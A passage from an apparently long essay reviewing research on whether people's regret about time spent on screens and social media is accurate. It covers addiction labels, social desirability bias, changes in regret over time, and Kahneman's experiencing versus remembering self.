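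Asking people sooner does not by itself remove the influence of cultural beliefs on their ratings. Better training can keep a belief out of the report, but it can't help when the belief has changed the feeling itself, because a low rating is then correct. A person who grew up hearing that free time is idleness may actually enjoy an evening of videos less than a neighbour who didn't.

### Calling it an addiction

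Some people not only call their time online a waste but also say they are addicted. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood studied this belief in 1,204 American adults who use Instagram, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). In a roughly representative group of 380, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially. Only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal or continued use despite harm.

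About 68 people thought they were addicted and seven or eight had the symptoms, a count so small that the second figure is imprecise. Part of the gap may also come from how people use the word "addicted", since they say it about a television series without meaning that they would suffer withdrawal.

Anderson and Wood suspected that the news encourages people to think this way. They searched US news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 and found 4,383 that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". But some of the 4,383 may have used the phrase to dispute it, and few journalists would write "social media habit" even in an article about habits. The counts also don't show that readers got the idea from the news.

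In an experiment with the other 824 people, one group first reflected on their own Instagram use as an addiction. They felt less in control of their use than the comparison group and blamed both themselves and the platform more for their overuse. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) describes the comparison group as going straight to the questions, so thinking about one's Instagram use at all might account for some of the effect. A third group that reflected on its use as a habit would help isolate the effect of the word "addiction".

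The experiment shows that a label can change how people judge their own behaviour, but it didn't measure regret, and the label's effect on regret is hard to predict. Regret involves self-blame, which the addiction label increased. But it also requires a feeling that one could have chosen differently, and the label reduced people's sense of control. Someone who thinks "I can't help it" might feel worse about themselves but regret last night's session less, because they don't see it as a decision. Participants in the first group averaged 44 years old, so the figures on self-described addiction may not apply to teenagers.

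Warnings may have a similar effect to labels. Lehenbauer-Baum and colleagues surveyed 291 people recruited through Instagram and Facebook, who used social media for about 22 hours a week on average. People who said that warnings made them question their own use scored higher on a questionnaire about symptoms of addiction. This held after the researchers accounted for people's motives and reported hours, and hours no longer predicted the scores once the other factors were included. The most likely alternative explanation is that people with a real problem take warnings seriously. The questionnaire and the questions about warnings also overlap, since both measure how troubled people are by their own use.

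### Good for me, bad for me

Other researchers study these beliefs as *mindsets*, basic assumptions that influence how people interpret events. In *Mindsets Matter*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2022) surveyed 29,284 Facebook users in 15 countries and obtained the company's records of how long each had spent on the site. Time spent had no significant link with well-being among people who thought Facebook was good for them and for society, but among those who thought it was bad, people who spent more time on it reported lower well-being.

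An hour on Facebook may feel worse to someone who believes it is harmful. The belief may also come from experience, if some people have bad experiences there and feel worse the longer they stay. Ernala and colleagues, some of whom worked for Facebook, say they cannot tell whether the belief causes the bad feelings or the bad feelings cause the belief.

The researchers also compared the company's records with people's own estimates of their time. Beliefs made more difference to the link between time spent and well-being when the researchers used the estimates than when they used the records. This is consistent with beliefs influencing both how people remember their use and how they feel about it.

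The survey also shows that not everyone has a low opinion of screens. On a scale from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), with 5 as neutral, people on average rated Facebook 6.7 for themselves and 6.4 for society. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and they were unusually keen users who spent more than twice as much time on the site as a random sample. But for people like them, the accessibility model predicts *more* favorable answers to general questions than to questions about one evening.

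In *Do mindsets really matter?*, a study of 1,858 young South Africans, Parry and Coetzee (2025) distinguished how much control people think they have over their social media use from whether they think its effects are good or bad. People who felt more in control used social media less and reported better well-being. Those who thought the effects were good used it more, but their well-being was no different. Parry and Coetzee doubt whether "mindset" is a useful concept here.

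This can be reconciled with the Facebook study. Believing that social media is harmful could make long hours on it feel worse without making people less happy overall, especially if they keep their hours down. The importance of control also fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that people regret sessions more when they feel they have overrun. But well-being is a judgment about life as a whole, and neither this study nor the Facebook study asked people to judge a particular session.

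### Guilt and poor recovery

A belief that screens waste time could do further harm if it makes people feel guilty while they are trying to rest. The survey by Reinecke, Hartmann and Eden described earlier fits this idea. People who felt guiltier about their media use recovered less, and the most tired people were more likely to feel guilty, so those who most needed rest apparently benefited least from it.

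Exhaustion could also cause the guilt. Someone who still feels exhausted after two hours of television may conclude that it did them no good, and feel guilty for that reason. A bad day could also cause both, since a pile of unfinished work tires people out, gives them something to feel guilty about and stops them from relaxing. The survey cannot separate these explanations because people recalled the whole day on one occasion.

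Tonietto and colleagues' experiments partly support the first explanation, since the researchers decided who read which article. But enjoying a short video is very different from recovering after work. Guilt also may not have been involved, because in the third study the critical articles reduced the pleasant feelings that students reported having had during the video but did not detectably increase the unpleasant ones.

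Newer studies describe guilt and self-judgment in more detail but have not settled the direction of causation either. Wirz and colleagues' participants felt guiltier after watching short videos than after watching television. This could be because they had a low opinion of short videos as a pastime, but they may also have enjoyed the videos less. Türkkan and Yücel (2026), in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, interviewed 28 Turkish students who used their phones for at least four hours a day and had them keep a journal for two weeks. Self-judgment was one of five main themes, which also included coping and control. Türkkan and Yücel think the themes may form a cycle, but they present this as their interpretation of what students said, not as an established cause.

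Guilt about being on the phone could plausibly spoil an evening's rest, and the resulting tiredness could lead to another evening on the phone. Researchers could test for this cycle by asking people over several weeks how tired they are when they start using their phones, how guilty they feel partway through and how rested they feel the next morning. They could then check whether guilt predicts poor rest when comparing evenings that began with the same level of tiredness.

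### The belief may be right

Relying on a belief can be reasonable, because a belief can summarise more evidence than one hazy memory. Suppose how a person's sessions felt varies around an average with variance s², and their memory of any one session has a random error with variance e². If they believe the correct average, the most accurate estimate of how a given session felt gives that average a weight of e²/(e² + s²) and the memory the rest. When the two variances are equal, each gets half the weight. As the memory fades and e² grows, the person should rely more on the belief, as people do according to the accessibility model.

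The argument depends on the belief being true of that person's own sessions. Ernala and colleagues point out that people can form beliefs about social media from their own experience or from what they read and hear. Someone who has often scrolled past midnight and felt dreadful the next day has good reason to think that late scrolling makes them lose sleep. A person can also work out that a session displaced something without any theory about screens. A psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain gives the example of picking up a phone after a hard day, with no clear intention, and finding that four hours have gone that could have been spent on other things.

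People also seem to know that whether leisure is wasteful depends on the circumstances. Tonietto and colleagues asked 153 students when leisure feels wasteful. Of these, 68% chose times when they were procrastinating and 64% chose times when they should have been working, but only 20% chose times when they knew that other people, such as their friends, were working. Most of these students, then, objected to leisure that displaces something else.

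The belief that leisure is wasteful can reduce enjoyment even when the leisure displaces nothing. The students watched the cat video during a scheduled break in a study they were already taking part in, but reading that leisure is wasteful still reduced their enjoyment.

Personal experience can mislead too. People who watch more television tend to be less happy, according to a study by John Robinson and Steven Martin described in *Unhappy people watch TV, happy people read/socialize, says study*. But as Robinson and Tracy note, unhappy people may choose to watch more. Similarly, someone who mostly scrolls on bad days will notice that scrolling and misery go together, and may blame the phone for a mood that came first. They also seldom find out how those evenings would have gone without scrolling.

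Researchers could test where these beliefs come from by comparing what people believe about their time online with records of their own sessions, including what else they could have been doing. If the beliefs come from experience, they should be harshest among people whose sessions displace the most. If people have mainly absorbed them from others, the beliefs should vary with what people read and hear, regardless of what their sessions displace. Guo and colleagues' participants regretted aimless browsing more than sessions they had started for entertainment, so they at least did not apply one belief to everything on their phones.

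## Do people report regret because it is the approved answer?

People may say that scrolling is a waste of time because they think the person asking believes it, even if they don't believe it themselves. *Social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, could account for some of the regret that researchers record.

Suppose the scroller in the running example says "I wasted last night." They may sincerely think so, because of lost sleep or a general belief about screens. They may think the evening was fine but expect the listener to disapprove. Or they may be deceiving themselves. In that case, they believe they regret such evenings, but they hold this belief because it suits their self-image, and it has no effect on what they do. Three kinds of check can help tell these possibilities apart.

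| Why the person reports regret | Anonymous form instead of an interviewer | Indirect question | Offer of a way to cut down, at some cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Same answer | Same answer | Often accepts |
| Wish to look good | Less regret | Less regret | Declines, unless someone is watching |
| Self-deception | Same answer | Same answer | Declines, or accepts and then gets round it |

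Indirect questions, such as questions about "most people", let people answer without exposing themselves. They can't detect self-deception, because the person believes the answer. A choice that requires giving something up can help detect it, but only roughly, because people also fail to act on sincere wishes when they are tired or tempted.

### What viewers said about themselves and about others

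Researchers tried these checks early on with television. In spring 1960, interviewers working for Steiner questioned about 2,400 American viewers in their homes. Half said how often each of fifteen reasons for watching applied to them, and the other half said how often the same reasons applied to "most people". The two groups gave similar answers about respectable reasons, such as wanting to see a particular programme. But 20% of the first group said they usually watched because there was nothing else to do, while 36% of the second group said this of most people. In the first group, 59% said they never kept watching to put off something they should be doing, while only 19% of the second group said this of most people.

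Steiner assumed that people know little about why others watch, so when asked about others they describe their own habits. If he was right, people were hiding their aimless viewing from the interviewer. They may instead have had a low opinion of other viewers. Either or both could explain why, among people educated beyond college, 14% said they usually watched for lack of anything else to do, while 49% said most people did.

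If people were concealing wasted time, the wish to look good made them report *less* of it. Someone who says they regret an evening online shows that they have respectable standards, but also admits to falling short of them. Social desirability could therefore push reports of regret up or down, depending on whether the person cares more about showing those standards or hiding the lapse.

Steiner also tried a less direct method. Interviewers showed people drawings of someone watching television, reading, playing golf, drinking at a bar and so on, then read out thoughts and asked which drawing fitted each one best. Television was the most common match for "Am I lazy!" (49%), and 15% chose it for "What a waste of time". Yet of the seventeen thoughts, people matched "I'll really regret this later" with television least often. Most matched it with the drinker. Since they were choosing the best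 match, this shows only that drinking seemed more regrettable than watching television, but it suggests that people can think of a pastime as lazy without expecting to regret it.

### Wanting one programme and watching another

Steiner then compared what people said they wanted with what they watched. He interviewed 237 viewers in the New York area who had kept a week's viewing diary for a ratings company three to six months earlier. An average week offered 33 serious informational programmes, and the average viewer was watching television during about nine of them. Viewers chose the serious programme 16% of the time. Those who had complained that television offered too little information chose it 18% of the time, compared with 13% for everyone else.

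New York had seven channels, so a viewer who picked one at random would have chosen the serious programme about 14% of the time. The complaint about information therefore had little connection with what people watched. Stated tastes better predicted whether people watched serious drama and music. Viewers who wanted more "food for thought" chose these programmes 39% of the time when they were on, compared with 28% for other viewers.

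Steiner thought the wish to give a suitable answer probably explained much of the demand for information, but not all of it. Some people may have wanted better programmes for the country's sake, as a person might support better schools without planning to attend one. Others may have wanted to watch the documentary but been too tired by the end of the day. One viewer had kept television out of a country home to avoid being "tempted to waste my time". That person was giving up something they enjoyed, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress the interviewer.

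Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, found a similar gap without asking anyone what they wanted. They analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail company. Customers kept a list of films they wanted, could have up to three at a time and paid no late fees. The researchers scored a film higher the more people felt they *should* watch it, as with a documentary, and lower the more they simply *wanted* to watch it, as with an action film.

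Customers kept the worthier films longer. Milkman and colleagues estimate that the same customer would keep a wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When people rented two films in a row, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the worthier film came first and 11.3% if it came second. Both differences are small. The researchers attribute them to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. People with this bias tend to prefer the documentary when choosing for next week and the action film when choosing for tonight.

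No interviewer was watching these customers, and an unwatched documentary took up one of their three places, so they are less likely to have ordered worthy films to impress others. They may have been flattering themselves, or they may equally have wanted to see the documentary, but not after work on a Tuesday. Regret is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who sincerely regrets scrolling past midnight and does it again the next night would leave the same log as someone who only claims to regret it.

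### Wrong answers given in good faith

Survey answers about viewing hours are also inaccurate, possibly because people are embarrassed. The Daily Herald's *Guiltless pleasure* reports that in 2000, 84% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had watched less than four hours of television the day before, although the ratings company Nielsen put the average that year at four hours and fifteen minutes. Even if the 84% had averaged three hours, the other 16% would have had to average nearly eleven to reach Nielsen's figure, so many people probably gave low figures. The article treats this as a sign of shame about watching television.

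People make the opposite error about news, claiming to watch far more of it than they do. In 2000, survey answers implied that 85 to 110 million Americans watched the network evening news on an average day, about three times Nielsen's figure of 30 to 35 million. Prior (2009), in *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*, tested whether people exaggerate to look like good citizens and found no support for that explanation.

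Prior first used a *list experiment*, which lets people report how many things they did without revealing which ones. In a telephone survey, one group heard four everyday activities, such as having a cup of coffee, and said only how many they had done the day before. A second group heard the same list with watching television news added. The averages were 2.55 and 3.26, so about 71% of the second group must have watched the news. When interviewers asked a third group directly, 66% said they had watched it. If people had been exaggerating to look good, the direct figure should have been higher. With roughly 300 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

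In a second experiment, the two explanations predicted opposite results. Before asking how many days in the past week people had watched network news, interviewers told some of them that many Americans watch it. This should lead people who want to look good to claim more viewing. Instead, those who heard the message reported an average of 0.4 fewer days than the 2.6 reported by those who didn't. Prior concludes that people have to estimate because they can't recall each occasion, and that mentioning other viewers helps them estimate better. Politically interested graduates, for example, seem to infer from their interest that they must watch often. In a later online survey, the same message had no clear effect overall, though it again seemed to lower the answers of people who took longer over the question.

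Prior's results show that an answer can be flattering and wrong but still honest. A person who tells a survey that they regret most of their screen time may be making an honest inference from their general opinion of phones, as the accessibility model suggests. Social desirability could still matter for reports of regret, which is more personal than watching the evening news. Researchers have no equivalent of Nielsen's figures for regret, so they can't tell how inaccurate these reports are.

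### What participants may think the researchers expect

Participants in studies of phone use may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, even if they don't care about looking respectable. Ahmed and colleagues asked about regret after sessions, and Guo and colleagues asked every evening, so by the second day participants in both studies must have known that the researchers were interested in regret.

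Guo and colleagues also asked whether participants agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Steiner noted that in personality tests of the time, the same people often strongly agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Giving half the participants a statement such as "I am glad I spent this time on my phone" would show how much this tendency affects the answers.

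Repeated questions could also create real regret, because they make people judge sessions they would otherwise not have thought about again. The regret people report would be sincere, but their answers would overstate how often people regret sessions when nobody asks.

A general urge to please the researchers would have raised all the regret ratings, so it can't explain why Guo and colleagues' participants reported regretting some uses more than others. But people may share an idea of which uses are respectable, and answering a friend's message is surely more respectable than watching whatever the app suggests.

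Neither study varied the wording of the question or the privacy of the answers, so neither could measure how much regret came from expectations. Tonietto and colleagues' check against such guessing concerned enjoyment, not regret. None of the studies of online regret described so far directly tested for this bias, and its size and even its direction remain unknown.

A list experiment with "regretted time I spent online" as the extra item could supply some of that evidence. It would need many more people than either of these studies had, because each answer gives little information about any one person.

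### Accepting a cost to use the phone less

The best evidence that people mean what they say is what they will give up. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and logged their phone use for several months in 2020. They offered a random group a tool for setting a daily time limit on any app. The tool blocked the app once someone reached the limit, and in most cases they could not override it immediately.

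Using the tool was optional and unrewarded, yet 78% of people who had it set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) than the group without it on the six most tempting apps and services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The limits that Ahmed and colleagues' participants ignored may have been easier to override than these.

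Allcott and colleagues also measured how much money people would give up to keep the tool. After three weeks, participants made a series of choices between keeping it for another three weeks and losing it in return for a payment, which ranged from slightly below zero to $20. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep it, or 20 cents a day. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choices took effect for only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly four people, so an insincere answer was very unlikely to have consequences. Living with the limits for twelve weeks is better evidence of sincerity because it was a real burden.

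People's answers to surveys also matched their behaviour. Those who said they wanted to cut down, or who reported more signs of addiction, tended to value the limits more and use them more. There would be little reason to expect this if people had given these answers only for show.

The amounts are similar too. About 57% of participants said they used their phones too much, and on average these people wanted to cut down by 34%. If we count everyone else as wanting no change, participants wanted to cut down by about 20% on average, not far from the 16% that the limits achieved. The comparison is rough, because people wanted to cut down on all phone use and the researchers had encouraged them to set limits that matched the cut they wanted.

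Self-deception doesn't seem to explain much either. People without the tool or any other incentive to cut back predicted their use over the next three weeks, with a small reward for accuracy, and their predictions were only about 4% too low. People who merely liked to think they were cutting down would probably have predicted a much larger drop.

People may still have set limits to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues cite work on exercise by Carrera and others, which found that people can sign up for such restrictions for this reason. They reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks after accepting them. In a later policy brief with the same main title, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that the effect lasted for six weeks after the final survey, when the app was still recording people's use but nobody was asking them about it. They also point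 out that the experiment came before short videos took over many feeds, and that the limits would probably have had less effect if the surveys had not guided people through setting them.

The experiment is evidence that people sincerely want to spend less time online in future, which is not quite the same as regretting a particular evening. To test whether the two are linked, researchers could ask people how much they regretted a session, then offer to block the same app at the same hour the next day for a small sum. If the regret is sincere, people should generally be more willing to pay after the sessions they regret most.

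## Does the verdict change as time passes?

How much a person regrets an evening online may depend on when somebody asks. Just after midnight, the scroller in the running example might be annoyed at still being awake. By morning they are tired, and a month later they have probably forgotten the session. Ten years later, they may regret spending so many evenings on their phone without remembering any one of them. These judgments can differ without any being mistaken, because the person knows and remembers different things each time.

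### Things people did and things they never did

In the 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued that people regret their actions more at first, but regret their failures to act more in the long run. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of their most regrettable action and most regrettable failure to act, both from the past week and from their whole life. For each period, people said which they regretted more. The answers split almost evenly for the past week, but 27 of the 32 chose the failure to act for their whole life.

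Gilovich and Medvec offered several reasons. People do more to put right an action they regret, and when they can't, they work harder to come to terms with it. They also romanticise what they never tried, and the worries that held them back seem less convincing over time. Bonnefon and Zhang, in *Intensity of recent and distant life regrets* (2007), add that the consequences of an action are clear straight away, while those of not acting seem to grow. Someone who never took up the guitar can keep imagining more evenings playing it, and may no longer remember how tired they were after work.

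*A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) repeated the Ithaca study with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Each visitor considered either the last few days or their life so far, then hung a card on one of two pegs to show which regret was greater.

| Share who regretted an action more | Recent regrets | Regrets over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
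| Ithaca, 32 people | 53% | 16% |
| Chicago, 2,600 people | 58% | 51% |

The shift toward regretting failures to act shrank from 37 percentage points in the original study to about 7, and such failures no longer dominated lifetime regrets. Richardson and Gilovich suspect this is because many visitors were children, whose "life so far" is short. The original sample was also small, so the 37-point shift may have been partly due to chance.

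*Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the original designs with 988 people online. Three showed the expected pattern, though more weakly. The design used in Ithaca and Chicago, in which people compare their own biggest regrets, did not. The pattern therefore seems real but modest, and it is least reliable for this kind of comparison, which is the most relevant here.

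Kahneman raised a different objection, that long-term regrets about not acting are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much. He then ran three studies with the original researchers. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) describes the results as partly resolving the disagreement. Regretted actions mainly evoked "hot" emotions such as anger, while regretted failures to act evoked nostalgia in some cases and misery in others. A person could therefore name the guitar as a lifelong regret yet feel less upset about it than about last night's scrolling.

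An evening online is hard to place in this scheme because it can be both an action and a failure to act. Someone who watched videos until one may regret both watching them and not ringing their sister instead. If Gilovich and Medvec are right, the regret about the videos should fade, while the regret about the call should last. By the time only the second regret remains, the person may not connect it with the videos at all, so a survey about regretted screen time would not pick it up.

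### Regretting the work instead of the fun

Other research suggests that people also become more forgiving of pleasure. Keinan and Kivetz's *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) argues that people feel guilty soon after choosing pleasure over work, but that the guilt fades. People who chose work may feel that they missed out, and this feeling lasts or even grows. "Hyperopia", the medical term for long-sightedness, here means giving up too much enjoyment for the sake of the future.

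To test this, they asked 63 airport travellers and park visitors to describe a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person to recall choosing either work or pleasure, either in the past week or at least five years ago. Everyone then rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

| What the person chose | Feeling now | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
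|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Pleasure | Guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Work | Regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Work | Feeling of missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Nobody in this study judged the same choice twice, and participants decided which occasion to describe. Almost anyone can recall an ordinary choice from last week, but a choice that someone remembers after five years was probably important. The comparison may have been between a missed drink last Thursday and a missed wedding long ago. If so, regret over any single decision might not have grown at all.

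Keinan and Kivetz avoided much of this problem by asking university students about the same kind of event, a winter break. A week after the break, 69 students thought about either that break or the one a year earlier. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements about having had too little fun, such as "I should have traveled more", and three about having been too idle, such as "I should have studied more". The average for the idleness statements was then subtracted from the average for the fun statements. The difference was −0.5 for the recent break, which indicates stronger regret about idleness, and 0.7 for the older one, which indicates stronger regret about missing out on fun.

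Twenty-four alumni answered the same questions at a reunion, 40 years after graduation. They felt less guilt about their college winters and a stronger sense of having missed out than either group of students did. But people who attend reunions may have done well in life, in which case their idle weeks did them little harm.

The change over a single year could arise simply because a student one week into term still has books to read, and by the following winter the exams are over. Guilt may fade because the feared harm never came, or because the student can no longer change the outcome. There is reason to prefer the later verdict only in the first case, where it rests on better information.

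The winter-break results also conflict with Gilovich and Medvec's account. All six statements concern things the students had not done, so regret over all six should have grown. Keinan and Kivetz (2008) point out in *Remedying Hyperopia* that regret over not working, studying or saving fell instead. They also report that the reversal weakened when people reasoned about such a choice instead of going by how it felt, which fits the idea that emotion drives the change.

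The evidence is stronger for some parts of their theory than for others. In a later experiment with students, regret at having chosen work or study was again higher for choices at least five years old (2.5) than for choices from last week (1.4). Regret at having chosen pleasure was lower for the older choices (2.2 compared with 2.8), but that difference could be due to chance. When people judged imaginary characters who had chosen between cake and fruit salad, they expected the cake-eater's guilt to fall from 3.8 after a day to 1.8 after five years, and the salad-eater's feeling of missing out to stay about the same. Most of the reversal they predicted therefore came from fading guilt.

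People can also foresee the reversal, but only if someone prompts them. Keinan and Kivetz asked train travellers which dessert they would regret more. When asked how they would feel in five years, 78% said the fruit salad, compared with 27% when asked about the next day. When the question gave no date, 24% said the salad, so people seem to think about the next day unless asked to look further ahead.

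### Whether this carries over to scrolling

Keinan and Kivetz limit their theory to real dilemmas, in which the pleasure is worth having. They exclude lapses, such as late-night television, in which the person already knows what would be best and gives in anyway. They suggest that someone who turns the television off doesn't later feel deprived, while someone who keeps watching may feel guilty for a long time. They did not test this, but scrolling in bed looks much more like late-night television than like a cruise.

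In Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), Keinan also suspects that the pattern doesn't hold at the extremes, for example among people so given to pleasure that they have no responsible decisions to regret. Someone who scrolls every night may likewise have no responsibly spent evenings to regret.

Under both theories, regret should last when a session displaces a better pleasure. Someone who stayed in with their phone and missed a friend's farewell party left something undone and also missed out. The predictions differ when the session displaces study. Gilovich and Medvec would expect "I never studied" to become more painful, while Keinan and Kivetz would expect it to fade along with the guilt. Researchers could therefore learn more by recording what each session displaced than by asking about overall screen time.

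Time online displaces nothing so memorable on most evenings. A person who puts the phone down at eleven is unlikely to wish, ten years later, that they had seen the videos they skipped, so they should seldom come to see resisting the feed as a missed pleasure. They will usually also forget the hour they did spend scrolling, and any guilt about it will go too, without their having reconsidered the evening and decided that it was fine.

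The total remains, and forty minutes online each night adds up to about 243 hours a year, or fifteen waking days of sixteen hours. Keinan and Kivetz argue that a longer view helps people notice when many small, sensible decisions have added up to a life with too little fun in it. In the same way, people might regret a year of small indulgences even if no single evening seems worth regretting.

The total hours can also mislead, because a person can add up the time but not the enjoyment. If every evening were like the one in the example, a year of them would contain 25,550 rating-minutes of pleasure, 3,650 fewer than the same time spent asleep. Looking back, the person might count the forgotten hours as time without pleasure, like the forgotten minutes in the earlier example, and greatly overestimate the loss.

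### Fading feelings and rosy memories

Even when people remember an experience, the feelings attached to it change. Unpleasant feelings tend to fade faster than pleasant ones, a pattern called the *fading affect bias*. In the example session, the pleasant blocks were worth 80 rating-minutes and the unpleasant one −10. Suppose that a month later the pleasant feelings are remembered at half their strength and the unpleasant ones at a quarter. The remembered values would be 40 and −2.5, so the bad part would cancel one sixteenth of the good part instead of one eighth. The balance would seem slightly more favorable, although the amount of sleep lost would not have changed.

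People also tend to remember holidays as better than they felt at the time, which psychologists call the *rosy view*. After a trip, they look through photographs and retell the story of a missed train until it becomes funny. The rosy view probably doesn't improve memories of scrolling through a feed, because few people revisit an evening of short videos in this way.

Memories do not always become more positive, either. Website ratings in Noponen's study changed little in a week, and participants in Scharbert and colleagues' study exaggerated bad feelings as well as good ones.

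### Delay in studies of media use

Researchers who study regret about phone use have mostly asked people about it within a day. Ahmed and colleagues found no link between how long after a session people answered the survey and how much regret they reported (a correlation of −0.01). But the analysis covered only answers given within an hour, so it doesn't show whether regret changes by the next morning or the next year. It also compared different sessions, and people who answered late may have been busy with something that affected their regret, such as a job they had been putting off.

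The interviews after the week of logging could have provided a second verdict several days later, but the researchers began each one by showing the participant their own regret ratings. People who have just seen their earlier answers are likely to stay consistent with them.

Guo and colleagues asked at the end of each day because regret over actions often appears early. If Gilovich and Medvec are right, regret is near its strongest then, so the timing suits a study of which features people dislike. But the ratings would be a poor predictor of how much people will mind in a year.

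Asking soon after an indulgence may also affect what people do next. Keinan and Kivetz offered students in their experiment a choice of five dollars or four Swiss chocolate truffles for taking part. Among those who had just recalled choosing pleasure over work the previous week, 10% took the chocolates, compared with 33% of those who had recalled doing so at least five years earlier. Each group had only about twenty people. Still, participants who report their regret every evening may become stricter with themselves as the study goes on, which would make their later sessions atypical.

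### Asking adults about their teenage years

People who grew up with smartphones are now old enough to look back on a decade of use. A poll could ask 25-year-olds whether they regret the time they spent on social media at 15. The answers would show how common this regret is among young adults today, which matters to parents and legislators, but not how they felt while using social media at 15 or whether they regretted it then.

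People who remember few specific evenings online may base their answer on what they have since read about social media and teenagers. They may also compare their adolescence with an imagined one full of friends and sport, although without a phone they might have watched television instead. They also know how things turned out, so someone who is unhappy at 25 may look for a cause in the time they spent online.

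A better poll would include regrets in both directions, as the winter-break study did. Besides "I should have spent less time online", it could include "I should have joined in more with what my friends were doing online" and "I should have worried less about my screen time". Similar items about television and homework could show whether people regret social media in particular or their teenage years in general.

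Even then, a single poll could not distinguish a change of mind from a difference between generations. Researchers would need to question the same people at 15 and again at 25, with records of how they spent their time in between. They could begin with participants in existing studies, such as Ahmed and colleagues' participants. Asking them today which of their sessions they remember, before asking whether they regret them, would show how many sessions they remember well enough to regret.

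## Which judgment better represents a person's interests?

Explaining why people's judgments of an evening online change, or differ from how the evening felt, does not show which to believe. *Preferring more pain to less* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, quotes a question Kahneman asked in 1994 while discussing painful medical procedures: "When the experiencing self and the remembering self disagree, whom are we to believe?"

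A person's *interests* are whatever is good for that person, which may or may not consist only of pleasure. A judgment has *authority* over those interests if it should override a conflicting judgment about what was good for the person. Some writers give this authority to the person's feelings at the time, and others to their considered judgment afterwards. Perhaps neither has it in general, because each is evidence about a different part of what is good for a person.

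None of these views settles who may decide for someone else. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that people always know what is good for them, but still think there are sound reasons not to interfere, such as the value of freedom and the risk that people will abuse the power to coerce others.

### The case for experience

*Back to Bentham?* contains the most precise argument for trusting what people feel at the time. The argument starts from the premise that, in the situations the paper covers, an episode is good or bad for a person because of how it feels.

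It also assumes that a minute of a given feeling counts the same whenever it occurs, so twice as many minutes count twice as much. Together with the three formal conditions above, this means that adding pain cannot make an episode better and adding pleasure cannot make it worse. Many economists think a rational person may care less about pleasures further in the future. Kahneman and colleagues reply that this makes sense only for someone deciding at a particular moment. Nobody has to view a finished episode from any particular date, so they see no reason to give its early minutes more weight than its late ones.

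The remaining premise is that people remember an experience by only a few of its moments. Kahneman and Riis estimate that a psychological moment lasts up to three seconds, which gives about 20,000 moments in a waking day and 800 in the forty-minute session. Under the peak-end rule, two of those 800 determine how the person remembers the session. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end. The scratch ruins the memory of the symphony but not the half hour of pleasure that came before it, even though people would say that it ruined the experience.

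If all three premises hold, the sum of the feelings should prevail over the memory whenever they disagree.

Kahneman and colleagues have evidence that ignoring duration is a mistake by people's own standards. A defender of memory could otherwise argue that people ignore it because they don't think it matters. In the researchers' unpublished experiments, almost everyone who chose between descriptions of a long and a short trial like those in the cold-water study chose the one with less pain. People ignored duration mainly when they judged such descriptions one at a time.

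Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what had come before, and this half later rated the whole procedure as less bad. If the later rating better represents patients' interests, then a minute of needless discomfort was good for them. The researchers hoped that a better memory would make patients more willing to return for further examinations. That might justify the extra minute, but it would do so by preventing later illness and suffering, which also count when we add up a person's feelings from moment to moment.

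### What the sum of feelings leaves out

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, agrees that a surgeon should not prolong pain to improve a patient's memory of the operation. He suggests that pain is bad in itself, so there should be as little of it as possible. This reason does not apply to pleasure, which he suggests matters because it is nice for the person having it, so other people should value it as that person does. If a concertgoer would rather leave after the best piece, nobody thinks they ought to stay for a pleasant but duller one.

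By the same reasoning, someone who would rather stop scrolling at the funniest video loses nothing important by missing ten mildly pleasant minutes. Broome admits that this contrast between pain and pleasure may not be coherent. If it is coherent, adding up how each minute felt is a better way to judge a colonoscopy than an evening of videos.

Another objection is that the sum leaves out meaning and achievement. Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, imagines a mountaineer who decides that a long, gruelling expedition was as good as life gets, whatever ratings taken during the climb would show. The mountaineer may remember the cold and still value the expedition this highly because they love mountains.

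Kahneman and Riis's partial reply is that people also feel meaning and its absence from moment to moment. People know when they are absorbed in something worthwhile and when they are killing time, and researchers could ask about this along with pleasure. But the mountaineer could have been bored and miserable for most of the climb and still be right to value it. If researchers ask about several kinds of feeling, someone also has to decide how much each should count, and the ratings don't provide those weights.

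The objection that adding up momentary feelings ignores opportunity cost is easier to answer, since we can compare the session's total with the total for sleep. In practice this comparison is difficult because ratings collected only during sessions don't give the total for sleep.

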